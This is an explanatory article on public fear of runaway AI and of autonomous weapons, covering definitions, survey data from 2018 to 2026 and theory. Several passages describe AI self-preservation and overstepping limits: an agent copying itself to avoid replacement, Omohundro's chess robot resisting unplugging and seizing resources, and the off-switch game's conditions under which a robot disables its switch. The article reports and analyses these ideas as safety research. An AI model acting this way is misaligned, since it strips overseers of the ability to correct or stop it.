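# Public fear of AI escaping human control, and its relation to fear of autonomous weapons

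## What "losing control" and "autonomous weapon" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) means machines that do work that would otherwise take human thought. In the second half of the 2010s, the fear that AI would escape human control spread together with the fear that armies would let machines decide whom to kill. These are separate problems, although films had long combined them in stories about armed robots that turn on their makers. An unarmed AI system could escape its operators' control, and landmines, which contain no AI, have for more than a century killed people whom nobody chose as targets.

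### Three ways of losing control

"Loss of control" has no settled meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large review of the research on AI risks, uses the term only for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It treats such cases as hypothetical. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect losses of control from public information, uses the term much more broadly. It counts a chatbot that gets around one of its own safety rules as technically a loss of control, and it cites an AI policy practitioner who complained that the term covers a "very wide spectrum".

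Runaway AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of its makers and operators, who cannot stop or correct it. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, to run its computers. The operators decide to replace it, but it first copies itself to machines they cannot reach and keeps running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a system would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. A system could escape control without malice or consciousness. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend, and the danger grows when that work fails. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities, notes that scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's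 systems have, so alignment research in practice deals with behaviour.

Control can also fail without any resistance from the machine, when it makes a mistake or meets a situation its designers did not foresee and does harm before a person can act. For example, an automatic gun guarding a military base might mistake a friendly helicopter for an incoming rocket, and the operator, who can veto the shot, might not have time to do so. *Losing Humanity* (2012), the Human Rights Watch report that brought "killer robots" to wide notice, cites the robotic-warfare expert Peter W. Singer as saying that the operator of one such American gun, the C-RAM, has half a second to override it.

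People can also give control away deliberately, by delegating decisions to AI. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an argument against building superhuman AI, describes a military commander facing an enemy with AI-enhanced command. Waiting for human staff work would make the commander slower than the enemy, so the commander hands one decision after another to AI. Each step is sensible by itself, and the machine obeys throughout, but in the end nobody can take the decisions back. Researchers often call this passive loss of control, as opposed to active loss of control, in which a system works against oversight. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) attributes the passive kind to competitive pressure and strong trust in the machines' decisions.

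*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), gives a broader account. They complain that most writers on the subject never define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, if there is enough disruption, and the machine can be far less than superintelligent. Control also depends on the person and the level. For example, a soldier may lose control of a weapon while the general keeps control of the battle. Because the definition is so broad, losses of control in this sense have existed for a long time. The definition is therefore more useful for explaining how control fails than for distinguishing catastrophes from ordinary setbacks.

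Misuse is harm that people do with AI that follows their instructions. It is worth comparing with these cases because someone keeps control. Human Rights Watch gives the example of a dictator who wants to crush an uprising and whose robots would obey an order to fire on civilians when human troops might refuse to fire on their own people.

Whether an event counts as misuse or loss of control can depend on whose side one takes. The US military's directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2012), uses "loss of control" mostly to mean control passing to unauthorized parties. If hackers seize an armed drone, its owners have lost control of it, but the hackers now control it.

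### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The definition does not depend on the weapon's shape or intelligence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, explains how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). A person switches the weapon on, and its sensors then measure properties such as heat, movement, shape or weight. When the readings match a "target profile", a general description such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle, the weapon applies force. The person who activated it therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

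Under this definition, whether a weapon is autonomous depends on who or what selects the target and triggers the force. Several things that people call autonomous therefore fall outside it. A drone does not qualify just because it steers itself, and a missile that homes in on a target a person has already chosen does not qualify either.

Familiar military machines can be ranked by how much of that work a person still does. The remotely piloted drone is at one end, since a person looks at the target and gives the command to fire, though the pilot may be on another continent. Next is the decision-support system, software that sifts military data and proposes targets or plans but leaves the decision to a person. It is not a weapon, and the ICRC excludes it from its definition of autonomous weapons. The ICRC still lists such systems among the military uses of AI that worry it, because their output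 can be unreliable and hard to predict.

A missile-defence gun in automatic mode is a borderline case. The US Navy first put one of these, the Phalanx, on a ship in 1980. It can by itself search for incoming missiles, identify which are threats, track them and fire thousands of rounds a minute, but a person supervises it and can stop it.

Loitering munitions are harder to place on the scale. These are drones that circle over an area until a target appears, then dive into it and explode. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, finds and destroys radar transmitters without anyone selecting a particular one. With early versions of the American Switchblade 600, an operator picked the target and gave up control only in the final dive. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, gives both examples and one that is harder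 to classify, the Altius drone. Its maker markets it as able to run a whole mission under loose supervision, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. If so, the same aircraft could sit at two points on the scale, depending on the orders of the army that flies it.

The landmine is at the far end. Its sensor may be a pressure plate, and its target profile may be a certain weight. Nobody supervises it, and it may lie in place for years before something triggers it. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. The American directive defines autonomous weapons in almost the same words as the ICRC but exempts mines from its rules.

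Such choices of definition explain some contradictions. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, while the ICRC says they are already in use. The two organisations largely agree about the hardware but define "autonomous" differently. Human Rights Watch classed the Phalanx as "automatic" and kept "autonomous" for machines that can cope with open, unpredictable surroundings. The ICRC's broader definition has the advantage of not requiring a judgement about how sophisticated a machine is. It also makes the category less alarming than its name suggests. According to the ICRC, armies generally use these weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians, and almost always with an operator watching in real time. Mines are the main exception, and special treaties restrict them because of the harm they have done to civilians.

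### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and campaigners describe the human role using the idea of a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, the weapon can select a target and fire on its own, but a person watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects a target and fires without any human input.

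These labels describe a person's position but not whether the person can do anything useful there. The C-RAM operator with half a second to act is on the loop, and so is a supervisor with ten minutes, good information and a habit of checking. People also tend to trust an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it can turn an approval into a formality. For this reason, Human Rights Watch (2013) treats a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision is so limited that the human on the loop is effectively out of it.

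Meaningful human control is an attempt to describe the missing quality. It requires a person to understand, direct and answer for each use of force. The ICRC's *Expert Meeting* report recorded broad agreement that humans must keep "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control, but much less clarity about what kind of control and how much.

The adjectives matter because governments use them in their policies. Forty-two states argued for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. NATO's principles refer to appropriate levels of judgment and care, and the United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators keep saying it does, as Michael Horowitz (2025) complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.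 The American wording is deliberately vague. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the right amount of judgment varies with the setting.

A naval officer who switches on the Phalanx in open sea, knowing that only missiles will fly at the ship, has made a well-informed decision about what it will shoot, but not about each shot. If meaningful control requires approving every target, the officer lacks it, and requiring it may get the ship sunk. If it requires only a responsible decision to activate the weapon, a commander could release a swarm of drones over a city for a week and claim to have it. Most of the dispute is over where to draw the line between these two cases, and whether one line can serve for all weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, in Arms Control Today, describes how a Senate panel tried to define the American phrase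 with a list of features, including a means for an operator to halt the weapon and records of how it selected its targets. Such a list is easier to check than the phrase itself, but it cannot show that the operator understood what was happening.

### Smart machines and obedient machines

A machine's capability can vary independently of whether it does what its users intend, although the armed robot in the films combines the two properties.

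| | Obedient | Disobedient |
|---|---|---|
| Simple machine | A ship's automatic gun shoots down an incoming missile | The same gun fires on a friendly aircraft after a sensor fault |
| Smart machine | AI-guided drones hunt the people a government has told them to kill | An office AI agent blocks its own shutdown and keeps running |

The gun in the top row fully meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and it needs little more than a radar and some fixed rules. The office agent is uncontrollable and has no weapon. Calling the faulty gun "disobedient" stretches the word, since the gun has no aim of its own. The American directive instead uses the term "unintended engagement" for force that hits people or things the operators did not mean to target. Its listed causes include human error, software bugs, enemy jamming and situations nobody foresaw.

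Opponents of autonomous weapons have reasons to worry about three of the four cells. The faulty gun is an accident, the government's drones are a case of misuse, and even the gun that works raises the question of how much a person should have to approve. Fear of runaway AI concerns the bottom-right cell. The two fears fully overlap only if a system in that cell gets hold of weapons. Delegation has no cell of its own, because people can hand over too much even to a machine that always obeys.

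### Why both fears rose between 2014 and 2019

Neither fear was new. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of computing and automation, had raised the possibility of losing control of machines decades earlier. Technology was part of what changed. In 2012, a system built with deep learning, a method in which layered networks of simple units learn from large amounts of data, won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, years before many experts had expected it. Deep learning added to both fears because software that recognises objects in pictures can also recognise targets, and a machine that learns moves its makers would not have thought of is harder to predict.

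Diplomacy brought autonomous weapons to public attention. A coalition of civil society groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* reports that 117 states agreed that November to hold a first meeting of experts in May 2014. They did so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. The talks became regular, and in November 2026 states extended them for two more years without agreeing to negotiate binding rules.

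When Human Rights Watch published its 2012 report, the Pentagon was already spending about $6 billion a year on unmanned systems, and the US Air Force had predicted that by 2030 humans would be the weakest component in a wide array of systems. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which applied deep learning to drone footage. Google worked on the project, but employee protests led it to announce in 2018 that it would not renew the contract. By then leading AI companies and militaries were visibly dealing with each other, and military interest has grown since. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported that the United States announced a military command devoted to autonomous warfare in September 2026.

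## What the public feared about AI in the late 2010s, and what it fears now

In June 2018, days after Google told its staff that it would let the Project Maven contract lapse, the polling firm YouGov asked 2,000 American adults questions about AI from Zhang and Dafoe, two researchers working with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that a sizeable minority feared what the technology might eventually lead to, while most people's worries about the next ten years were much more ordinary.

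### Americans in 2018

Respondents expressed fear when asked about high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Asked to suppose that such machines could one day exist and to judge their overall long-run effect on humanity, 12 percent chose the worst answer, "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", and another 22 percent chose "on balance bad". About 27 percent expected a good outcome, 21 percent expected a neutral one, and 18 percent did not know. Most probably did not think of these machines as remote, since the median respondent saw a 54 percent chance that they would exist by 2028. Even so, slightly more people supported developing them (31 percent) than opposed it (27 percent). Women were less supportive than men (25 percent against 39 percent), although some commentators had described worry about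 advanced AI as a male preoccupation.

The 12 percent did not necessarily fear runaway AI, because the answer they chose described an outcome without giving its cause. Someone who pictured a machine revolt would have chosen the same answer as someone who pictured a dictator with a robot army.

People were much less afraid of AI when asked about the coming decade. Each respondent rated five dangers randomly chosen from a list of 15, which included natural disasters, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. "Harmful consequences of artificial intelligence" ranked near the bottom for both likelihood and impact, next to synthetic biology. About 35 percent thought the damage from AI would be severe or catastrophic if it occurred, compared with 69 percent for weapons of mass destruction.

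Although widespread harm from AI ranked near the bottom, respondents on average gave it about a 44 percent chance of happening within ten years, based on the midpoint of each answer range. They gave large cyber attacks about 69 percent. The order of the dangers is more informative than these percentages, which should not be taken literally. Zhang and Dafoe point out that the averages imply that about eight of the 15 global disasters would strike within a decade, and that people may simply have chosen answers near the middle of the scale.

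They offer two explanations for AI's low ranking. The average American may not have seen it as a substantial global risk, or people may have worried about advanced AI but expected the harm to come more than ten years later. The second explanation fits better with the 12 percent who thought of extinction. But it requires that many people expected high-level machine intelligence by 2028 and its worst effects only some years afterwards. That is possible, but nobody asked them when they expected those effects.

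Another set of questions covered 13 problems that governments and companies might have to manage. Respondents rated four as especially likely and important: threats to data privacy, AI-assisted surveillance, fake and harmful content online, and AI-enhanced cyber attacks. All four had been in the news that spring. The item closest to runaway AI was "value alignment", the possibility that AI systems doing their programmed jobs might make decisions against their users' values, "such as physically harming people". It fell in a middle group that respondents thought about 7 percent less likely than the top four.

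About 58 percent of respondents called it very important to manage autonomous weapons, nearly the same share as for surveillance. But they thought these weapons were 7.6 percentage points more likely to affect people around the world than people in the United States, while most other items showed only small differences. Trust in their own armed forces may be part of the reason. Forty-nine percent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in the US military to develop AI in the public's interest, compared with half for university researchers and 19 percent for Facebook.

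### The accident that kills a tenth of humanity

Of the 13 items, "critical AI systems failure" comes closest to combining the fear of losing control with the fear of military AI. Respondents read that armies and the operators of power grids, highways and hospital networks might come to use AI, and that some people worried that failures or accidents in these systems could kill at least 10 percent of all humans. Respondents placed the item in the least likely group, and only 53 percent called it very important to manage, the lowest share for any of the 13.

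Zhang and Dafoe found it odd that people had rated the value alignment item, which described injuries to individuals, as more important than an item describing the worst catastrophe in history. They concluded that respondents had given lower importance scores to events they thought unlikely. If so, a low score does not mean that people would have been indifferent to the event.

This reading is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The share answering "very important" was 56 percent for value alignment, only about four points higher, and with fewer than 800 people rating each item, chance alone could produce a gap that size. Many respondents also probably had something milder than mass death in mind, such as blackouts and hospital breakdowns. About 37 percent gave this item better than 60 percent odds of affecting large numbers of Americans within ten years, and it is hard to believe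 that more than a third of the country expected an AI accident to kill a tenth of humanity by 2028. The item also describes loss of control through error, without any resistance from the machine, so it cannot show what people thought of runaway AI.

### Hopes and fears in Britain

*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, asked more directly about machines gaining power. It surveyed 1,078 people in Britain and showed those who had heard of AI eight short statements about what it might do. Four were hopes and four were fears, and each fear described how one of the hopes could go wrong. Respondents saw the statements in random order, without labels, and rated each from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The table counts scores of 1 to 3 as concerned and 8 to 10 as excited, and it groups likelihood scores the same way.

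| Statement, in brief | Concerned | Excited | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hope (immortality): medicine lets us live forever | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Fear (inhumanity): we become more machine than human | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Hope (ease): computers do more tasks for us | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Fear (obsolescence): machines replace the need for people | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Hope (gratification): AI becomes the perfect friend | 30% | 11% | 18% |
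| Fear (alienation): we prefer AI's company to people's | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Hope (dominance): smarter weapons strengthen our military | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Fear (uprising): computers become more powerful than us | 45% | 7% | 30% |

"Dominance" was meant to be a hope, but twice as many people were concerned about it as were excited. Cave and colleagues suggest several possible reasons: people don't identify with "their" military, feel they have no say in what it does, or object to machines that target and kill. The statement mentioned only smarter weapons, which can still leave every decision to a person, so it measures unease about military AI in general. Fewer people worried about the weapons than about the uprising, but more people expected the weapons.

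Being replaced, at work or in friendship, caused more concern than either. The researchers admit that they worded the statement on obsolescence badly, because it covered both jobs and relationships and so overlapped with alienation. Even allowing for that, computers becoming more powerful than people was not the main fear in this survey, though 44 percent had come across the idea in the media or in conversation.

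When the researchers asked people to describe AI to a friend, a quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, and 36 replied with little more than a word such as "scary" or "creepy". About 62 percent of respondents felt unable to influence how AI develops. Some blamed their age, and others thought technology would advance whatever anyone did ("that shit's out of the bottle now", one wrote). About 30 percent said nobody asked for their views or wanted them. These answers express a loss of control over AI's development that has little to do with machines disobeying people.

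Across the EU, 88 percent of people agreed that robots and AI "require careful management" in the 2017 Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey, and 7 percent disagreed. Zhang and Dafoe repeated the question in the United States and got 82 percent agreement, with no detectable difference when they asked about AI alone or robots alone. A person who likes AI can easily agree that it needs careful management, as one might about electricity or medicines, so these figures don't show near-universal alarm. In the same Eurobarometer, 54 percent of women and 67 percent of men viewed AI positively, and fewer than half of all respondents had heard, read or seen anything about it in the previous year.

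### How the fear travelled

Much of the public argument in these years centred on Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, neither of whom was an AI researcher. In late 2014 Hawking, a physicist, told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, compared building it to summoning a demon. In 2015 both signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which associated them with that fear as well. In 2017 Musk said that competition between nations for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war, and that an AI might start the war itself if it judged that striking first was the most likely way to win. Hawking warned in the same year that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, and gave powerful autonomous weapons as an example of the danger.

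Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied thirty years of *New York Times* articles up to 2016. They found that coverage of AI was consistently more hopeful than fearful, but that worries about losing control of it had grown in the later years.

The best-known scare of the period began with an experiment at Facebook. In June 2017 researchers there described chatbots they had trained to bargain over books, hats and balls. The chatbots first learned from human negotiations in English, then practised on each other for points. They were scored on the deal, not on grammar, so they drifted into repetitive strings of English words that people could hardly follow. The researchers wanted chatbots that could bargain with humans, so they adjusted the training to keep them to ordinary English.

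About six weeks later, news sites around the world reported that Facebook had shut down an AI because it had invented its own language, and some said engineers had done so in a panic. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, publicly called the coverage irresponsible and pointed out that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI.

The story was partly true, because the chatbots had optimized for the score they were given instead of what their makers intended, which is a small and harmless example of an alignment failure. The rest was wrong, since the chatbots were not hiding anything or resisting anyone, and their makers could change them at any time.

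Such stories and warnings spread widely, but it is much less clear how much they changed people's minds. Zhang and Dafoe tested the warnings' effect directly. All their respondents read that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. A randomly chosen quarter read nothing more, and another quarter also read that America should invest to stay ahead. The remaining two groups read instead that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI that they did not fully understand or could not control, risking accidents such as a rapid, automated escalation involving nuclear weapons. One group's warning ended with Musk's sentence about a third world war, and the other's with Hawking's about the worst event in the history of civilization.

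Everyone then said how far they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that made the race worse, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even at some cost to its own advantage. Only the text with Musk's quotation had a detectable effect, and only on the first statement. Zhang and Dafoe report that it cut agreement by 27 percent, but this is a fall in the average score on a five-point scale, and it sounds larger than it was. Among those who read the text, 46 percent agreed and 20 percent disagreed, compared with 49 and 14 percent among those who had read nothing extra.

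People who read Hawking's warning saw the same paragraph about uncontrollable weapons, but they supported military investment as much as people who had read no warning. If the warning itself had changed opinions, it should have done so in both groups. With three messages and two statements, there were six chances to find an effect, and the one that appeared may be due to chance. But reading a few sentences on a screen is a weak test of how several years of headlines affect people.

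The British survey is another reason to be cautious about blaming the press. Tabloids often illustrated even harmless AI news with the robot from the *Terminator* films. Yet 39 percent of people with lower incomes and less education had come across the idea of an uprising, compared with 47 percent of better-off people. This surprised Cave and colleagues because the tabloids had promoted the idea so heavily.

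### Autumn 2026

By September 2026 the loudest warnings came from the companies that build AI. An Anthropic researcher resigned, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading American companies to slow down together, and Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed the idea. Politico began polling within days, as Landymore (2026) recounts in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

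Politico reported that 63 percent of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day, a finding quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent of the 2,064 adults surveyed online thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Without the "moderate" answers, the total is 37 percent. Forty-eight percent wanted to pause AI development, and 31 percent wanted it to continue. Kamala Harris's voters were more likely than Donald Trump's to see at least a moderate risk (70 against 60 percent) and to want a pause (58 against 44 percent). According to Landymore, only 26 percent dismissed AI leaders' warnings as a marketing stunt.

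In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed on this. About as many adults said the same of protecting workers, and about half said it of promoting innovation. The question did not specify what would threaten human control, so respondents may have had in mind runaway AI, careless companies or people handing tasks to AI too hastily. One interviewee, a truck driver from Minnesota, mentioned *Terminator*, but his main concern was a line of self-driving trucks running day and night on his route.

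His priorities seem to be common. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that voters leaned towards economic disruption when asked to choose between that and AI falling out of human control. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, calls this a curious phenomenon. One explanation is that people discount the risk for its probability or distance, as Zhang and Dafoe suspected in 2018. Another is that telling a pollster "likely" takes little effort and doesn't commit people to much.

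### Why these polls do not make a trend line

The difference between 12 percent in 2018 and 63 percent in 2026 does not show that fear of extinction has grown fivefold, because polls taken within a few months of each other in 2026 differ by almost as much. A poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, which The Pulse of NH covered in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, found that 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival.

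| Poll | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, June 2018 | High-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad, possibly human extinction" | 12% |
| The Argument (Jain), May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| ABC and the *Post* (The Pulse of NH), 2026 | AI brings a "high risk" of human extinction | 33% |
| Politico (The Blaze), September 2026 | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or the risk is significant | 37% |
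| The same poll | As above, plus "moderate" risk | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concerned about a threat to human survival | 73% |

These questions measure different things. A person can be concerned about something they consider unlikely. The 2018 question made respondents choose a single overall outcome, so anyone who thought a good result more likely but extinction quite possible could not say so. In the Politico poll, the same person could have answered "moderate" and been counted in the 63 percent. The 2018 question also concerned a hypothetical future machine, while people in 2026 were judging a technology that many of them used. Some polls sample all adults, and others only registered voters.

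Comparing two polls can mislead even when their questions are almost identical. In February 2026, 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026). A later AP-NORC poll put the figure at 64 percent, so opinion seems not to have moved. But 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while the three substantive answers in the AP-NORC results account for practically everyone. Leaving out Pew's unsure respondents raises its figure to 75 percent, which would suggest that worry fell between the two polls.

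Polls that repeat the same question over time provide better evidence, but their results are mixed. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63 percent of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, 7 points more than two years earlier. Yet Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that when voters described their feelings in their own words, the share who said they were afraid or called AI dangerous fell from 16 percent in 2023 to 10 percent. These results can both be right, since "worried" covers jobs and schools as well as danger. In Gallup's (2026) repeated survey, attitudes to AI improved for two years and then became less favorable in 2026. General unease has therefore probably risen lately, but nobody has asked the same question about runaway AI from 2018 to 2026, so the growth of that fear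 remains unmeasured.

Comparisons within a single poll are safer, because everyone answered the same questions in the same week. Cyber attacks were among the leading worries in 2018, well ahead of catastrophic failures. In the ABC poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. Nearly as many people saw a high risk of losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62 percent) as saw a high risk to jobs (65 percent). The fear of losing that ability is close to the passive loss of control that researchers describe.

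The age pattern, by contrast, has reversed. In 2018, 85 percent of Americans over 73 called the typical item on Zhang and Dafoe's list of AI problems very important, compared with 40 percent of those under 38. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI than people over 60 were, and in the ABC poll, 65 percent of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 and over.

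## The view that AI itself could turn against people

Many people who tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity probably have no particular mechanism in mind. Researchers who share the fear worry about a capable machine with a badly specified goal. The machine would not need to be conscious or hate anyone. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the machine keeps running and has plenty of resources, so it would have reason to secure both, even at people's expense.

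### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument to AI researchers in Memphis in March 2008. An earlier speaker, Ron Arkin, had talked about the ethics of military robots and suggested that some listeners might have preferred to hear about chess machines. Omohundro replied that even a chess robot could be harmful (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009).

A robot could turn against people without fear, greed or anger, because doing so helps it reach its goal. Suppose its only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. If someone unplugs it, it wins no more games. A robot that can foresee this, and that picks whichever action leads to the most wins, will act to stay plugged in. If the person keeps trying to unplug it, permanently stopping them leads to more wins, and nothing in the goal counts against murder. More computing power,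 and money for chess tutors, would also help it win, so Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, expects the robot to break into computers and rob banks unless something in its goals or surroundings prevents it.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that people have no drive to file tax returns, but file them to avoid trouble that would get in the way of much else they want.

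Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, divides the argument into two claims. His "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence, meaning skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, could go with more or less any final goal. A highly intelligent machine could care about nothing except calculating the digits of pi, so greater intelligence would not guarantee greater kindness. His "instrumental convergence thesis" is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate goals because these help with so many final goals. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

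Giving the machine a modest goal might not help. Bostrom considers a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, there is still a tiny chance that it miscounted, so it can use more resources to check, and then to check again. If using those resources has no downside for the machine and it has no other use for them, it never has a reason to stop.

Bostrom also warns that a machine's good behaviour while it is weak is poor evidence of what it would do with more power. While the pi machine depends on people, it gets more digits by cooperating with them. If its situation changes so that destroying humanity would get it more digits, the same goal would lead it to do that.

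The physicist Max Tegmark brought the argument to a wider readership in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, where he wrote that the danger comes from AI's competence rather than from malice. He compared such an AI to a heat-seeking missile, since a person being chased by one has no reason to care whether it is conscious.

These arguments describe what a certain kind of machine would have reason to do, but they don't show that anyone will build one. They apply only to a machine that pursues its goal consistently, for example. Omohundro expects machines to do so because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying for trips and end up where they started. A machine able to rewrite its own program would have reason to remove such flaws. Bostrom is more cautious, since an agent loses little by holding somewhat inconsistent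 beliefs if nobody offers it bets that exploit them. He also notes that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for a machine that lacks the technology to use them efficiently, and that rivals of similar power make the decision more complicated.

Philosophers have also questioned the theory behind this view. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for a step to "promote" a goal, and examines whether existing accounts can support the argument. Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018) tests the theory against four objections. One came from Tegmark, who had asked whether a goal stated in everyday terms would still have a clear meaning for a machine that understood the world as particles.

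Salib's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) disputes one of the drives Omohundro proposed, self-improvement. If people have reason to fear machines more capable than themselves, so does a machine that could create a more capable successor, and it may therefore choose not to. This would make rapid self-improvement less likely, but it would not change the reasons for resisting shutdown and gathering resources.

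In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) saw no evidence that aligning autonomous machines' goals with human values was extremely hard. He warned that simple proposals tend to reproduce the same behaviour in a more complicated form, but he never concluded that people should stop building such machines.

### The off-switch game

An obvious response to a misbehaving machine is to switch it off. Turing suggested in 1951 that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a machine would have reason to let people switch it off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the paper, summed up the self-preservation argument by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

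In their game, a robot considering an action has three choices. It can act at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

Suppose the robot estimates a 60 percent chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −20. The person knows which value is correct.

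| The robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10, because the person allows it | 0, because the person presses the switch | +6 |

Waiting is best because the person's decision contains information that the robot lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the incentive to wait as the difference between the value of waiting and that of the next best choice, which here is 6 − 0 = 6. The incentive also equals the smaller of the average benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off (0.6 × 10 = 6) and the average harm it would risk by acting at once (0.4 × 20 = 8). The researchers prove that with a rational person the incentive is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

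A robot that is certain the action is worth +10, by contrast, gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfect judge, because acting and waiting both yield 10. If the person wrongly presses the switch one time in ten, waiting yields only 9, so the robot does better by disabling the switch. It will do so even if its certainty is unjustified. If the real odds are still 60 to 40, the average result for the person will then be −2.

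The reassuring result assumes that the person is rational and informed. If the person presses the switch at random, waiting gives the robot no information, and in the example it would do better to switch itself off. Milder human error matters more as the robot becomes more confident that its action is good. If the chance of a good action rises to 90 percent, with the same payoffs, acting at once yields 7 on average and waiting for a perfect judge yields 9. But if the person chooses wrongly one time in five, waiting yields 6.8, and the robot has reason to bypass the person. At the original odds, waiting would still be clearly better with the same error rate, yielding 3.2 on average. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality.

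A robot should sometimes ignore a person's instructions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. The worry is that a machine far more capable than its supervisors might give their judgment as little weight as the car gives the toddler's.

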